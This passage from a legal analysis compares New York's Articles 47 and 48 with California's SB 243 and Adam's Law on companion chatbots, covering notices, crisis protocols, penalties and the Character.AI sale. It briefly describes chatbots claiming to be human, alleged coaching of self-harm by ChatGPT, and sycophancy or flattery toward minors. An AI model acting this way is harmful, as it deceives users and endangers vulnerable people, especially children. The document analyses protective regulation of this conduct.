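| Annual reports | None | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 1, 2027 | California |
| Suitability warning | None | A statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | California |

The exclusions differ most for general assistants. New York's depends on how a company designed and marketed the product, while California's requires that the bot be "used only" for the listed purposes, which is hard to claim for an assistant that also discusses personal problems such as divorce. California also exempts game characters only if they cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game.

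New York's disclosure rule is stricter because it covers even users who could not be misled into thinking they are talking to a human. But California's rule has no timetable and can require a notice sooner. If a character insists an hour into a conversation that it is a real woman in Fresno, an operator that waits for New York's next three-hour notice could violate SB 243.

California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing the companion from producing suicide or self-harm content. New York's law has no explicit equivalent and relies on the word "addressing". It is more explicit than SB 243 about detecting what users express, and only New York's law defines self-harm to include injury without intent to die.

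SB 243's limit on sexual content for minors covers only visual material of sexually explicit conduct and statements directly telling the minor to engage in such conduct. It might not cover a written erotic role-play with a 15-year-old.

The first annual reports under SB 243 are not due until after July 1, 2027, but they will cover 2026, because each must state how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year. An operator that has not counted its referrals since January will have to reconstruct the number. The reports will also be hard to interpret, because SB 243 allows them to contain only the referral count and the operator's protocols, not the number of users or missed cases. A high count could mean that an app detects suicidal expressions well, or that many of its users are in danger.

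### One product for both states

Most of the duties fit together in a single product, though an operator could instead apply each state's rules according to the user's location. The notice can read, "This companion is artificially generated and not human. You are not communicating with a human." For known minors, the three-hour notice also includes a suggestion to take a break. The operator also needs a rule that displays the notice immediately if the companion claims to be a person.

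The crisis protocol should use New York's definition of self-harm and cover both the user's messages and the companion's replies. The operator then has to publish the protocol, record each referral with its date and state, and put the suitability warning in the app. SB 243 also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not name any. An operator that adapts an established clinical scale can at least explain its choice.

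If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, an operator that uses New York's notices everywhere would be sending potentially harmful reminders to isolated adults in states that do not require such reminders. To avoid this, the operator could limit the repeated notices to users in New York and minors in California, and give everyone else only the opening notice.

### What California changed in 2026

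California has already rewritten part of SB 243 through SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill.

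The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes all three of SB 243's duties toward known minors: disclosure, break reminders and limits on sexual content. It keeps the general disclosure rule, the suicide protocol and the duty to publish it, and leaves the annual reports and the suitability warning unchanged. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties start on July 1. For those six months, neither statute will require break reminders or limits on sexual content for minors in California. This gap looks like a drafting accident, and operators would gain little by switching off protections that they must soon replace with stronger ones.

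Under the new law, operators can no longer avoid duties by not knowing who is a minor. They must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect this to mean mostly receiving an age signal from the phone's operating system. Determining browser users' ages is harder because California's proposed regulations do not accept a user's own statement of age. The law sets no later start date for the age requirement, so it appears to apply from January, before the protections that depend on it. An operator that keeps children out has to meet only the age requirement and publish how it does so.

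Operators that admit children will have to turn off the companion's memory of past conversations and its push notifications by default, with some flexibility on memory for users aged 16 and 17. The default limits are one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change them. Adam's Law requires notices that the child is interacting with AI, repeated "periodically during extended interactions". A child on the default limits would never reach a three-hour reminder, so operators will need a shorter interval. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

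When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text allows it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct way to reach 988. This is less strict than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent, where practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

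Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children, including physical, financial and severe psychological harm, and document what it did to reduce them. (The enacted text requires this assessment before such releases, not annually as GovBuddy's summary says.) An independent auditor must check compliance by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later, and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032.

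Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), so the version written to work with it should apply. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors starting January 1, 2029, which is also the first audit deadline. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of Adam's Law and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over many of the law's protections.

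Two other companion chatbot bills stalled on August 30. SB 300, which would have amended SB 243, had passed the Senate 38–0 but went to the Assembly's inactive file, as CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records. AB 2023, a children's safety bill, went to the Senate's inactive file at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both SB 243 and Adam's Law, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

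## Enforcement by the attorney general

Only New York's attorney general can sue under Article 47, whereas California lets some injured users sue companion chatbot companies. Section 1703, which AGORA reprints, allows a case whenever the attorney general believes "from evidence satisfactory to them" that an operator has violated the law or is about to. To win the case, the state would still have to prove the violation in court. Because the section covers violations that are about to happen, the state could sue before a launch, for example if a company has advertised a companion app for next month that has no crisis protocol.

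The attorney general can ask a court to order the operator to stop and to impose civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The court can also grant "such other remedies" as it finds appropriate, which might include refunds to subscribers or an outside monitor. The penalties go into a suicide prevention fund, and injured users get no share of them. The same budget bill created the fund, which is in the joint custody of the comptroller, the tax commissioner and the Office of Mental Health.

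Article 47 doesn't give companies a cure period, a set time to fix a fault and avoid a penalty. An operator that repairs a broken notice is therefore still liable for the days when it didn't work, although the attorney general may choose not to seek penalties for them. The article also doesn't give the attorney general power to make rules. The office can publish its views on what "reasonable efforts" or "unprompted" mean, but only courts can decide those questions, and a settlement may leave them open.

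### Calculating the maximum penalty

The law is unclear about whether breaches of both duties on the same day count once or twice. The table shows the maximum penalty under each reading.

| Length of violation | One penalty per day | Separate penalties for each duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 30 days | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| 365 days | $5.475 million | $10.95 million |
| November 5, 2025 to December 5, 2026 (396 days) | $5.94 million | $11.88 million |

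Section 1703 sets the penalty "for a violation under" section 1701 or 1702, which suggests that each duty carries its own penalty. An operator could reply that $15,000 "per day" caps the total for each day. It would be a strained reading to count each affected user as a separate violation, though the state might try. With 10,000 users, the penalty would be $150 million a day, and a law meant to work that way would more naturally set a penalty per user.

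How to count the days is also uncertain. If a companion has no crisis protocol, every day that the operator offers it in New York probably counts. If the three-hour notice fails to appear, the count could include only days on which somebody chatted long enough to need one. The penalties are all maximums, and the statute does not list factors for courts to consider in choosing a lower figure.

### Private lawsuits in California

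Under SB 243, a person who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an injunction, damages and attorney's fees. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Suppose an app with no crisis protocol has one user in Fresno and another in Buffalo. Both tell the app they want to hurt themselves, neither gets a referral, and each ends up with an $8,000 hospital bill. The Fresno user can sue under California's SB 243 for the $8,000 and legal fees, but must show that the violation caused the injury. If the bill were $300, the award would be the $1,000 minimum.

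A user can only complain to the attorney general about a breach of Article 47. A court is unlikely to infer a private right of action, since the legislature gave enforcement to the state and the enacted law omits the right to sue that a stricter bill included. The user could still sue for negligence or a defective product, as Megan Garcia did over her son's death, and might cite the breach as evidence of negligence.

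Private suits don't depend on the priorities of one government office. They also expose companies to large claims over small lapses. For example, 2,000 users who each allege one violation could seek $2 million. Requiring plaintiffs to show an injury limits this risk, because a person who merely missed a notice may have trouble showing harm.

### What the attorney general has done so far

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a lawsuit or settlement under Article 47. The attorney general's office may have opened investigations under the law, since these often stay confidential, but its known actions against chatbot companies have taken other forms.

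Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12. She sought documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, and the treatment of minors and seniors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that James acted for a coalition of 42 states and also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

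A subpoena demands evidence and does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The reported topics do not include crisis referrals or notices, but the documents could help determine whether Article 47 covers ChatGPT, because they may show what OpenAI designed the assistant to do.

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). New York did not join them. The suits allege that ChatGPT coached people to hurt themselves or others and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers.

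These states relied on general consumer protection laws, so they don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion. New York also has a general law against deceptive business practices, which James could use alongside Article 47. Article 47 would make one part of such a case easier, because the state doesn't have to show that the company deceived anyone if a covered product has no crisis protocol.

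### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale. On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general, including James, filed a notice asking that any sale include protections for users. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) explains that one of their concerns was that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access.

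James's office cited New York's companion law, Article 47, in its statement about the notice, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer that runs the app for New Yorkers must follow the law regardless of the sale agreement. But the law does not require several things the coalition wanted, such as age checks and a way for users to delete their data before a sale.

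The dispute grew in November, when 42 attorneys general opposed the terms of the sale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the company's plan to transfer chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) quotes the coalition's argument that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that "state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require". The coalition thus treated compliance with companion laws as a condition of the sale, which differs from using those laws to seek daily penalties.

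The lead bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, up from its opening offer of $10 million in cash, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. A Disney company won a license to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

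The agreed terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. That meets part of the states' demands, but the states had also objected to selling sensitive chats and any chats that users wrote as minors. The buyer would apparently still get a 19-year-old's conversations from three years ago.

The sale is not final. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close around December 31. Smirks and Pangs would then become the operator, and Article 47 has no grace period for new owners. The maximum penalties for one violation that continued for a full year would exceed a fifth of the cash Smirks and Pangs has offered for the app.

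### The new enforcement unit

On November 17, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. Its main job is to enforce the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. It will also help enforce the companion law, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit and is still building its team.

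ASSET could make Article 47 cases more likely, since judging a detection protocol takes technical skill. But it will have to divide its attention among companion apps, scams, data security and the RAISE Act.

### Article 48 and the ban on features for minors

Governor Hochul signed Article 48 on October 28, 2026. The article, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), leaves Article 47 in force and adds much stricter rules for users under 18.

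| | Article 47 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Users protected | Everyone | Minors |
| Chatbots covered | Those that simulate a sustained relationship through three listed features | Generative AI systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language |
| Main duty | Crisis protocol and recurring notice | No "unsafe" features for minors |
| Maximum penalty | $15,000 per day | $25,000 per violation |
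| Power to make rules | None | Attorney general |
| Private right of action | None | None |

The wider definition includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, whether or not they ask emotional questions. Bots for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. Systems that businesses use internally are also exempt.

Article 48 lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. An operator may not give a minor a chatbot that:

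- claims to be human, alive or capable of human emotions, or deceives minors about being a machine;
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or acts as an authority figure;
- offers personal opinions, emotional appeals, flattery or sycophancy;
- asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- uses health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session;
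- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- produces sexually explicit material;
- puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.

The attorney general can add other features by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Two of these features, unprompted emotional questions and the use of remembered personal information, also help define an AI companion under Article 47. A product with all the defining features of an AI companion therefore cannot lawfully offer them to minors. A romantic app that expresses concern about a user's week would have to give teenagers an ordinary chatbot instead or exclude them.

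The memory rule could also interfere with suicide prevention. ChatGPT would appear to break the rule if, the day after a 15-year-old made suicidal remarks, it used a safety summary about them. Article 48 contains no exception for safety. An operator could argue that Article 47 still requires reasonable efforts at detection, because the new law states that it does not "supersede, amend, or repeal" the old one. The attorney general should settle this by regulation before companies switch off a useful safeguard.

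Operators may offer adults the features barred for minors if they check users' ages. An operator that doesn't check ages must remove these features for every user in New York, so not knowing that a user is a minor is no defense. Until the state's own rules on age checks are in force, an operator may accept a user's claim to be a minor but not a claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information used immediately after the check.

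The remedies are also broader. Besides penalties, the attorney general can seek damages, restitution, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Article 48 does not define what counts as one violation. If every reply counted as one, sending a single flattering reply to each of 1,000 minors could bring penalties of up to $25 million.

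Sources disagree on the effective date. The bill's text sets it at January 1, 2027, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) gave the same date when Hochul signed the bill. But *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a report on the ASSET announcement, gives June 2027. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will amend them the next year, which could explain the later date, but no published amendment confirms it. January 1 is therefore the legal date and the one operators should prepare for.

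The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, called the bill's definition of a chatbot too broad. It argued in a May memo that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor, replied that lawmakers had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, the teenager for whom California named its law. Common Sense Media backed the bill, and the Assembly passed it unanimously.

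The law does not forbid minors to use chatbots, so the Council overstates what the text requires. The Council's practical concern is stronger, because no company can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a student or give an opinion about a novel, and some may exclude teenagers rather than risk penalties of $25,000 per violation. Regulations that define sycophancy and personal opinions narrowly would reduce that risk. The case for the bans on encouraging suicide or secrecy does not depend on those definitions.

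### Possible challenges to Article 47

A company could argue that federal law preempts, or overrides, Article 47. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in 2025. A president cannot cancel a state statute by order, although StateScoop describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, where the department would have to show that New York's law conflicts with a federal statute or a constitutional rule.

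Congress could pass a statute preempting state AI laws. In June, state lawmakers urged it to reject the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that they said would do this. A single national rule would spare companies from tracking dozens of definitions. States reply that Congress has done little, so preemption without equivalent federal duties would leave users with less protection. Attorney General James joined a bipartisan coalition against an earlier federal attempt to limit state AI safeguards.

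The other likely challenge is compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies deliver a message, but in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a company's own services. The disclosures must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The opening notice should survive this challenge because "You are not communicating with a human" is true, short and about the product.

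The three-hour notice is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. A challenger could cite researchers who think reminders may distress isolated people, and argue that the state is burdening speech without evidence of a benefit. New York could answer that operators choose their own wording and that one sentence every three hours is a light burden.

The crisis referral raises a different problem because it makes operators advertise someone else's service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics tell patients about state services, including abortion. An operator who compared the 988 message to that notice would have a weak argument, because a suicide hotline is far less controversial than abortion and the court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

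Even a successful challenge might remove only part of Article 47. Under section 1704, a court that finds one provision invalid must leave the others in force. If a court struck down only the duty to repeat the notice, operators would still have to provide the opening notice and the crisis protocol.
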